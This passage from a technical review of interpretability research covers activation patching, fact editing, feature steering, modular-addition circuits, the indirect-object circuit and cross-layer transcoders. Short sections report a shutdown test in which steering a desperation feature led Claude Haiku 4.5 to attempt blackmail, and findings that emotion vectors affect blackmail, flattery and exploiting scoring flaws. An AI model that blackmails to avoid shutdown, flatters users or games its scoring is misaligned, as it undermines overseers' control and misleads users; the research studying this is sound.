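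Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The patch that removed 47% of the preference changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as a failure to find anything relevant. A model could lose half its preference by going from a probability of 50.5% to 50.25%, without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect is still large for one component, because several components often contribute to the same task, and three with effects of this size would change the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just force one particular answer.

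Wu and colleagues, like Makelov and colleagues, found that the position of the name is in the residual stream after layer 8, and hardly at all in the MLP layer. They disagree about how to describe a direction that changes the output when a patch separates it from the rest of the layer. The patch's effect can't settle this, because it would be the same under either description. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which all the earlier components have to write to, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

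### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it. They used GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92% as the Space Needle's location. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name reduced this to 0.1%. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring MLP layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned. If most of it returns, those layers carry information about the fact.

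"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP layer's output weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The paper tested these edits at several layers for 652 facts that GPT-J knew, and compared the success of each edit with the causal tracing result for the same fact and layer.

The tracing results barely helped predict where edits would work. Their correlation with edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

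One reason for caution is that ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain within most layers. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%.

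Hase and colleagues suggest that a transformer builds up information about a subject over many layers, and that a strong edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Editing shows where a researcher can change the model's answer, which is a different matter from where the information is, so they don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong about the information's location. Their experiments covered only simple facts in short English prompts and two models that are now old.

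In many of GPT-2 XL's middle layers, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost entirely stopped working. So ROME can succeed by activating a dormant path through a layer, whether or not that layer stores the fact.

### Predicting influence from connections

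A feature affects the output through the components that read it, so knowing which components those are should help researchers predict what steering the feature will do. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) tried this with features that look alike, and described the work in *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes that Anthropic published in May 2026.

Their main example is the question "What is the color of grass?" Two features active on this question seem to represent green, since both respond to text about the colour and directly raise the scores of words for green. But inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other changes nothing.

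Goel and colleagues then looked at which later features each of the two features connects to. They ranked the connections by virtual weight, adjusted for how the connected features activate together, so that the ranking would reflect ordinary text. The feature that had no effect on the answer connects mainly to features for the hexadecimal codes programmers use for colours. The influential feature connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green".

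If so, inhibiting the colour-code feature should change the model's answer when that answer is a colour code. Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green, and the model correctly answered 00FF00. When they inhibited the feature, it answered 0000FF, which is blue.

They then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when they inhibited it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely inhibiting each one was to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

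| What Claude Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| Text and the output words it raises | 0.446 |
| Text and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the output words did, but even the best score is closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. With only 10 groups, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. According to the notes, readers should treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

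Goel and colleagues also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Of several candidate features related to desperation, only one connected to features for acting on desperation rather than discussing it. That feature was also the only one that led the model to attempt blackmail when amplified.

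### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made a more extensive case that representations influence behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier commercial model. They asked the model to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a direction they call an emotion vector. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text from these vectors.

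To test whether these vectors matter, they gave the model pairs of activities from a list of 64 and recorded which it preferred. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, for example, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

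These correlations show only that the vectors contain information about the model's preferences. To test whether the model uses that information, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose again while they added a vector at the words describing half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of steering closely followed the vector's original correlation with the scores (r = 0.85).

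This is better evidence than a single successful steering experiment, because the correlations in unaltered runs predicted the direction and rough size of each vector's effect. There is no obvious reason why a vector that worked only through a dormant path would follow this pattern. Still, adding each vector at half the average size of the residual stream's activations, across several middle layers, is a substantial change. The researchers also report that emotion vectors influence how often the model resorts to blackmail, flatters users or exploits flaws in how a task is scored. They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

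The preference experiment shows that an emotion vector at the words describing an activity changes the model's choice of A or B, but it doesn't identify the steps in between. Attention heads must carry some effect of the vector from those words to the position where the model answers, and other components may transform it along the way. Sofroniew and colleagues measured one direct connection by multiplying the vectors by the model's output weights, and found that the "desperate" vector raises the scores of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". But this connection only affects the next word at the position where the vector is present, so it can't explain how a vector at the description of an activity changes a later choice.

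## Why the same representations can serve different circuits

Studying the emotion vectors more closely wouldn't have told Sofroniew and colleagues which steps lead from a vector to Claude's choice, for a reason that we can set out as a short argument:

1. A circuit includes connections and operations as well as features. Two networks with the same features have different circuits if they connect those features differently or compute something different from them.
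2. The features do not determine the connections or the operations.
3. So even a complete list of a network's features can leave open which algorithm the network runs.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. The first restates the definition of a circuit, so only the second needs evidence. The best-known evidence comes from networks that do a kind of addition.

### Two ways to add on a circle

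In addition modulo 12, numbers start again at 0 after 11, much like hours on a clock, so 9 + 10 is 7. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. About a third of their one-layer transformers learned embeddings that place the numbers neatly around circles, and the paper focuses on these.

With 12 numbers instead of 59, neighbours on the circle are 30 degrees apart, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 4 is at 120 degrees. A network could add 3 and 4 in at least two ways.

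The clock method, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the angles. Here 90 + 120 = 210 degrees, which is where 7 sits. But the network stores coordinates, not angles, and adding two angles A and B by their coordinates requires multiplication:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Attention can do the multiplying, because it multiplies whatever it copies by a weight that itself depends on the input.

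The pizza method averages the two points. The midpoint between 3 and 4 lies at 105 degrees, at a distance of cos 15° ≈ 0.97 from the centre. The midpoint between 9 and 10, which also add up to 7 on the clock, lies opposite it at 285 degrees. Other pairs that add up to 7 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, and each of the 12 answers has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint, or equivalently the pair of opposite pizza slices that the midpoint falls in.

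One way to do that is to double the midpoint's angle. Both 105 and 285 degrees double to 210, the position of 7. If the midpoint has coordinates (x, y), the following point lies at roughly double the angle:

( |x| − |y| , (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 )

The midpoint of 3 and 4 is (−0.25, 0.93), which gives (−0.68, −0.35), at 207 degrees. The midpoint of 9 and 10 is (0.25, −0.93), which gives exactly the same result, since absolute values ignore signs. This method needs no multiplication of one input by the other. Two ordinary neurons can compute an absolute value between them, one passing on positive numbers and the other passing on negative numbers with the sign reversed. (The trained networks use a more complicated version of this formula.)

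Both methods end by giving every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The formulas differ only in the factor at the front of the pizza score, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For the correct answer, the scores are:

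| Sum | Answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 2 + 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 + 6 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 + 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 3 and 9 sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The pizza method therefore gives all 12 answers a score of zero. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are also at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. The clock method handles these sums as easily as any others.

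So the two methods predict different errors. A researcher who knew only that the network represents numbers on a circle couldn't tell whether it would make more errors on 3 + 9 than on 3 + 4.

### Telling the networks apart

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a network that gave every position the same fixed attention, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. Both networks learned circular representations and added correctly, but the fixed-attention network behaved like the pizza algorithm and the ordinary one more like the clock algorithm.

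One test compared how an answer's score responds to a tiny change in the first number's embedding with how it responds to the same change in the second's. The two responses are the same in the pizza method, because only the sum of the embeddings matters. In the clock method, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The average similarity of the two responses, called gradient symmetricity, was 99.4% for the fixed-attention network and 33.4% for the ordinary one. The clock formula gives an average of 0%, so the ordinary network was not a pure clock.

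Another test used the factor that depends on the difference a − b and appears only in the pizza score. The researchers grouped the sums by this difference and measured how much the correct answer's score varied within each group, relative to its variation over all sums. This ratio, called distance irrelevance, would be 0 if the difference alone determined the score. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

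The fixed-attention network adds correctly despite the pizza method's weakness with opposite numbers, because it has several circles with the numbers in different orders. On one of them, consecutive numbers are 17 places apart. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. When Zhong and colleagues left this network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. The ordinary network's accuracy with only one circle did not depend on the difference. With one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

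The fixed-attention network had six circles. Three of them alone gave 99.7% accuracy, while the other three alone gave only 16.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the three weaker circles formed early in training to handle opposite numbers, and that the network later mostly stopped using them. All six are visible in the embeddings, so a researcher who looked only there wouldn't know that the network barely relies on half of them.

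The researchers also trained networks with attention set at various points between fixed and ordinary. Across these networks, behaviour switched quite sharply from pizza-like to clock-like as attention became more flexible. Some networks fell in between, perhaps because they used the clock method on some circles and the pizza method on others. A network can use more than one method, and Lindsey and colleagues later found that Claude adds two numbers along two paths at once.

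### Are they really different algorithms?

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that these networks all run the same algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a method of solving one large problem in modular arithmetic by solving several small ones. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because the other numbers below 91 that leave that remainder, such as 23 and 36, are not on the first list.

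According to McCracken and colleagues, each circle in a network provides a clue like this. In the first MLP layer of clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, the input to most neurons is close to a simple wave in a plus a simple wave in b:

input to neuron = cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

Here s and t are the values of a and b that activate the neuron most. Each neuron therefore supports a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and combining a few circles singles out one answer. This works even when the modulus is prime and the exact theorem can't split it into smaller factors. The number of circles the networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts.

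This account is compatible with the difference between the clock and the pizza. McCracken and colleagues call their algorithm abstract and say it can be implemented in different ways, just as two programs can search a road map in the same order but store their lists differently. They use "algorithm" to mean the strategy of the whole neural network, while earlier papers used it to mean what happens on one circle.

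Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenge the difference between the clock and pizza networks more directly. For every pair of numbers, they plotted the inputs to all the neurons that work with a given circle. If a network averages its embeddings, the points should fill a flat disc. They did in the pizza network, and also in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in both. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each type and found that the neurons in both types generally responded most strongly to pairs whose numbers were close together on the circle. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

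Their evidence that the clock network isn't a textbook clock is strong, and its gradient symmetricity of 33.4% also supports this. But their measurements don't show that the two types of network are the same. They say that the types are very close on every measure, yet they call the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong". They also found a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention that respond to a + b directly, which suggests that attention does some multiplication. Perhaps these networks mostly use the pizza method and use the clock method a little. We would still need to explain why the correct answer's score depends so much on the difference a − b in one of the original networks and so little in the other.

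### If there is only one algorithm

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the clock and the pizza are no longer an example of networks learning two algorithms on the same circle. If networks trained on a task reliably learn the same algorithm, researchers who have worked it out once can make a good guess at the algorithm when they see the same features again. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, even when different components carried it out.

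But that would be a guess based on experience of other networks, and the circle alone would still fit either method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reached their conclusion by examining how neurons combine the embeddings, which is part of the circuit.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained two types of network without attention, which can replace the earlier example. One type adds the embeddings of a and b before the MLP layer, and it produces the disc again. The other places the embeddings side by side, which keeps the two angles separate and gives a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The output of this second type hardly depends on a − b, so it has no special difficulty with opposite numbers. The two types are at nearly opposite extremes on the two measures that Zhong and colleagues devised. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hypothesise that both types approximate the same map from two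 angles to their sum, but by different intermediate steps. Researchers need to know those steps to predict which sums will be hard, whether or not we call both versions one algorithm.

One could object that a complete list of features would include the intermediate ones. A feature for the midpoint would suggest the pizza method, and a feature for the sum of the angles would suggest the clock. A longer list does narrow the possibilities. But even a record of every activation on every input may not be enough, as we can see from two very simple networks with one feature each for Dallas, Texas and Austin:

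network 1: Texas = Dallas, Austin = Texas

network 2: Texas = Dallas, Austin = Dallas

In both networks, all three features are equally strong on any input. The only difference is that the Austin feature gets its input from Texas in the first network and from Dallas in the second, where nothing uses Texas. Deleting Texas would therefore remove the answer from the first network and have no effect on the second. A researcher would have to look at the weights or intervene to tell the networks apart.

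Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice in which activity in both halves of a brain region predicts the animal's next movement. Each half could maintain this activity separately, the two could maintain it together, or either could back up the other. When the researchers silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time. So either half could maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which nobody could have known from recordings alone.

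### What a full account of a circuit contains

A full account of a circuit has to identify its parts, what information each part takes as input, how it transforms that input, and which later parts use the result. Researchers should also test the parts together, because every step in the account can be correct while another path produces much of the behavior.

The standard example is the circuit in GPT-2 Small that finds the repeated name in a sentence and predicts the other one, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John met for lunch, John gave a book to". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built sentences like this from 15 templates in *Interpretability in the Wild*. GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two scores was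 3.56 logits.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. It replaces what one attention head passes to certain later components and leaves everything else the head does alone. The replacement activations came from versions of the sentence with three unrelated names. They began with the heads that directly affect the scores for the two names, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on. The result was a circuit of 26 heads (out of 144) in seven classes:

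| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Word after the first "John" | Bring in information about the word before it |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and pass on the same position by another path |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Read that position and make the name movers attend less to "John" |
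| Name mover | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The negative heads make the model less likely to give the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

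The account describes how each class of heads works as well as its effect. For example, the S-inhibition heads lower the chance of "John" by changing where other heads attend. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's GPT-5's description of the circuit, in which these heads suppress the score of "John" at the final position. GPT-5 identified the right class of heads and roughly the right effect, but missed the change in attention that produces it.

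### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by removing heads and measuring the average gap between the two names' scores. To remove a head, they replaced its activations with their average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps grammatical information that other parts may need and that setting the activations to zero would destroy. Below, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, F is the average gap, and M \ K is the model without the set of heads K.

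**Faithfulness** means that the circuit does the task about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

When the researchers removed everything outside the circuit, the gap fell from 3.56 by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them to answer. Either one is perfectly faithful by itself, but an account of the model should include both. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 Small, the gap shrank by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

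**Completeness** means that the circuit and the model still match after the same heads have gone from both:

|F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit

In the example of two identical circuits, removing the one the researcher found leaves her circuit empty, while the model still works. Checking every possible set of heads would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, entire classes, and sets from a search that added heads one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The circuit passed on the random sets and entire classes, but the search found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original gap.

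**Minimality** means that the circuit has no idle parts. For every head v, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a real difference:

|F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K and v))| should be large for some K

The test includes the set K to account for backups, because removing one of two identical circuits changes nothing until the other is removed too. Every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed, but the bar was low, since some heads changed the gap by only about 1% of its original size.

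The tests also show why faithfulness alone is a poor way to judge a circuit. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was more faithful than the full circuit, differing from the model by only 0.1, but it did much worse when they removed random sets or entire classes of heads. Even a circuit that passes all three tests may not be the right one, since many different circuits can pass them.

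Another test of the account is whether it predicts errors. The circuit relies on only one name appearing twice, so repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues gave the model passages with an extra sentence about Mary in the middle, such as "Mary had a good day". The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

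The account has a large gap because the researchers studied only attention heads. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing every MLP layer after the first left the model unable to do the task. The researchers also couldn't explain what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend. Researchers still use the task as a test case, partly because they can compare new findings with the known circuit, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) does.

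### One prompt or every input

The formulas for modular addition describe a global circuit. They cover every sum the network can receive (3,481 when the modulus is 59), so they show what it would do with any input. Wang and colleagues' circuit describes average behaviour on sentences from 15 templates. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced for one prompt, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, shows only what happened in that run.

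Tracing a circuit on a single prompt can miss what it computes in general. Part of the pizza method, for example, takes the absolute value of the midpoint's vertical coordinate. For 3 + 4 the coordinate is 0.93, so the network passes it on unchanged. For 9 + 10 it is −0.93, so the network reverses its sign. A researcher who traced only the first sum would conclude that this part copies its input, and one who traced only the second would conclude that it reverses the sign. Both would be right about their own prompt, but to discover the absolute value they would have to compare the two prompts or read the weights.

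Some of Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from the weights. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, they took the model's early activations for a name and multiplied them by a head's weights, as if the head were attending only to that name. The name was then among the model's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This result doesn't depend on the other words in the sentence, but the finding that these heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John" depends on signals from earlier heads.

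Knowing what a head does in general may not reveal its role in a particular circuit. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" appears once in a text and "Harry" appears again, induction heads help the model predict "Potter". In the indirect-object circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

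Testing every input also does not guarantee an explanation of every step. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on all possible inputs to confirm that it doubles the angle, but did not work out how its neurons do this. Nobody can run a language model on all possible inputs. Its weights show every connection that could matter, but whether a connection does matter depends on which features are active and where the attention heads attend. A global circuit for a language model would have to include those conditions as well as the connections.

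## How features are linked into circuits in language models

The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 Small consists of whole attention heads and leaves out almost everything the MLP layers do. A circuit made of features could include a step as specific as a "Dallas" feature activating a "Texas" feature. But sparse autoencoder features are hard to connect to each other, because each autoencoder describes the activations at a single point in the network, and an MLP layer of nonlinear neurons usually lies between one such point and the next.

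A feature's effect can depend on which other features are active, so a fixed weight can't always describe it. For example, a neuron might take two features, A and C, as inputs and output ReLU(A + C − 1). If A has a strength of 2 and C is off, the neuron outputs 1. Deleting A reduces the output to 0, so A accounts for 1. If C has a strength of 1 instead, the neuron outputs 2, and deleting A again reduces the output to 0, so A now accounts for 2. In a language model, a feature's effect passes through thousands of neurons that also respond to many other features.

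### Estimating connections between autoencoder features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) measured effects instead of looking for fixed weights. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Then they compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each feature, they asked how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if that feature were as strong as it is in the other input.

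Patching every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated each effect from the slope, which is how fast the output changes as the feature's strength changes:

estimated effect = average slope × change in the feature's strength

The slope at one point can give a wrong estimate. In the example above, when C is off, deleting A lowers the neuron's output by 1. But the slope at A = 2 is 1, which gives an estimate of 1 × 2 = 2. The slope is 0 from A = 0 to A = 1 and 1 from A = 1 to A = 2, so the average slope is 0.5, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Marks and colleagues averaged the slope over ten points. They estimated the effects of connections between features in a similar way and kept the features and connections with the largest effects.

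The researchers' autoencoders failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, so they kept each autoencoder's error in the circuit as a part that nobody can interpret.

The researchers tested the method on subject-verb agreement, including sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to choose between "do" and "does". When they left the earliest layers intact, fewer than 100 features and error terms reproduced most of the model's performance. To study one circuit closely, they cut it down to 86 parts, which reproduced only 21% of the performance. In that circuit, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the inserted clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause.

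The connections in these circuits summarise how one feature's strength affects another's on the tested sentences, but they don't show what the neurons in between compute.

### Transcoders

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda traced circuits with a different kind of sparse network, the transcoder. It learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The formula for a transcoder looks like the one for an autoencoder, except that the sum approximates the layer's output instead of its input x. The features together therefore approximate the layer's computation. The nonlinearity is inside each feature, which turns on when its input is large enough. Two transcoder features are connected only through the residual stream, which adds up the outputs written to it, and the attention heads, which copy information between positions. If both features are at the same position,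 the strength of their direct connection through the stream is a virtual weight, the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach in 2025. One problem was that giving each layer its own transcoder produced repetitive paths. When they traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. In many models, activations in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so a signal becomes weak relative to later additions unless the model keeps amplifying it.

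Their solution was the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can then replace a whole chain. If xₙ is the stream entering layer n's MLP, the CLT computes:

feature strengths at layer n: aₙ = JumpReLU(Eₙ xₙ)

predicted MLP output at layer n: ŷₙ = D₁ₙ a₁ + D₂ₙ a₂ + … + Dₙₙ aₙ

The weights Eₙ determine what the features at layer n read, and D₁ₙ contains the directions that features at layer 1 write into layer n's output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. Training minimises a loss with two parts, much as it does for an autoencoder:

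loss = Σₙ ‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here yₙ is the true MLP output, ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of everything feature i writes, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises and then levels off at 1, so a feature is penalized for being on, but the penalty hardly grows as a strong feature becomes stronger. This should reduce shrinkage.

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP neurons with CLT features and call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. Small errors in early layers affect the inputs to later features, so they can grow from layer to layer.

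### The local replacement model

To study one prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that works only for that prompt. They run the original model first and record its activations. Then they make three changes to the replacement:

- They add an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the original MLP output and the CLT's prediction.
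- They freeze the attention patterns, so each head attends to each position exactly as much as it did in the original run.
- They freeze the normalisation factors. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, by an amount that depends on the stream itself, and the researchers hold this amount at its recorded value.

After these changes, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold in each feature. Everything between features is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the connection from a source feature s to a later target feature t has a definite size:

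edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

wₛₜ = Σₙ dₛₙ · (Jₙ eₜ)

Here aₛ is the source's strength, dₛₙ is the direction it writes at layer n, and eₜ is the direction the target reads. The matrix Jₙ describes how the stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from the source at layer n to the target. The sum covers every layer from the source's to the one before the target's.

In an invented example, a Texas feature at the word "Dallas" has strength 4 and writes the vector (1, 0) for each unit of strength. An attention head at the last word gives half its attention to "Dallas" and otherwise copies the vector unchanged, so (0.5, 0) arrives per unit. A feature for saying "Austin" reads the direction (2, 1), so the weight between the two features is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the edge is 4 × 1 = 4. A feature for saying a capital adds 1.5 and an error term adds 0.5, which brings the total to 6. This is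 above the "Austin" feature's threshold of 3, so that feature is active at strength 6.

The edge of 4 is exactly the Texas feature's share of the total, but deleting that feature would lower the "Austin" feature by more than 4. The remaining total of 2 is below the threshold, so the "Austin" feature would fall from 6 to 0.

An attribution graph collects these edges for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the input tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the replacement model explains them.

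### Why the graph is a hypothesis about the original model

In the local replacement model, the edges into each feature add up to its total input, so the attribution is exact. The error terms guarantee that the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original model, so this match is not evidence that the graph is right. The outputs would match even if every feature in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) were switched off, because the error terms would then supply the entire MLP output.

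Even a CLT with no errors could have the wrong connections. In the two simple networks from the previous section, the Austin feature got its input from Texas in one and from Dallas in the other, yet all the activations were the same. A CLT trained only to reproduce such activations won't necessarily learn the connections the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement to approximating a curve by a straight line at one point, where the two match but may diverge as soon as something changes.

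The researchers therefore test a graph by changing features in the original model. They alter what a feature writes over a range of layers, hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, and let the later layers run with attention still frozen. If feature A writes a direction that feature B reads, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B. Predictions about later effects are more informative, such as whether weakening B also weakens feature C and changes the answer.

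Deleting a feature is often not enough to change the output, so the researchers have to push features to negative multiples of their original strength or add new ones at well above their usual strength. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so removing them leaves much of it in place. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the tests are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

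### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of direct influences, the total influence along paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A² covers two-step paths, A³ covers three-step paths, and I is the identity matrix. If Dallas supplies 0.6 of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", then Dallas influences "say Austin" by 0.3 along that path. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

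Pruned graphs still contain many features that seem to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found many features for saying "during", none of which was active on all twelve. The researchers therefore group similar features by hand into supernodes, such as "say Austin". They tried to automate this but found no method that worked well enough.

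Grouping features makes the graphs readable, but researchers have to judge which features belong together. Lindsey and colleagues settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which reduced the risk of choosing groups to fit the results.

The weights between features also exist apart from any prompt, which suggests a way to find global circuits. The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them have some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a measure of how the two features activate together:

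adjusted weight = weight × (average of source × target) / (average of target)

Many more of the strongest connections make sense after this adjustment, but the adjustment handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the adjustment reduces the weight between them to zero.

### The Dallas circuit

Lindsey and colleagues used this method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the simplified graph, the answer "Austin" comes from these main steps:

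- Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
- Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general.
- The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin".

The model works out the answer in these two steps, but the researchers found that it also uses a shortcut alongside them.

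They then inhibited each group in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. These results fit a circuit in which one branch identifies the state, another determines that the answer should be a capital, and the two join near the end.

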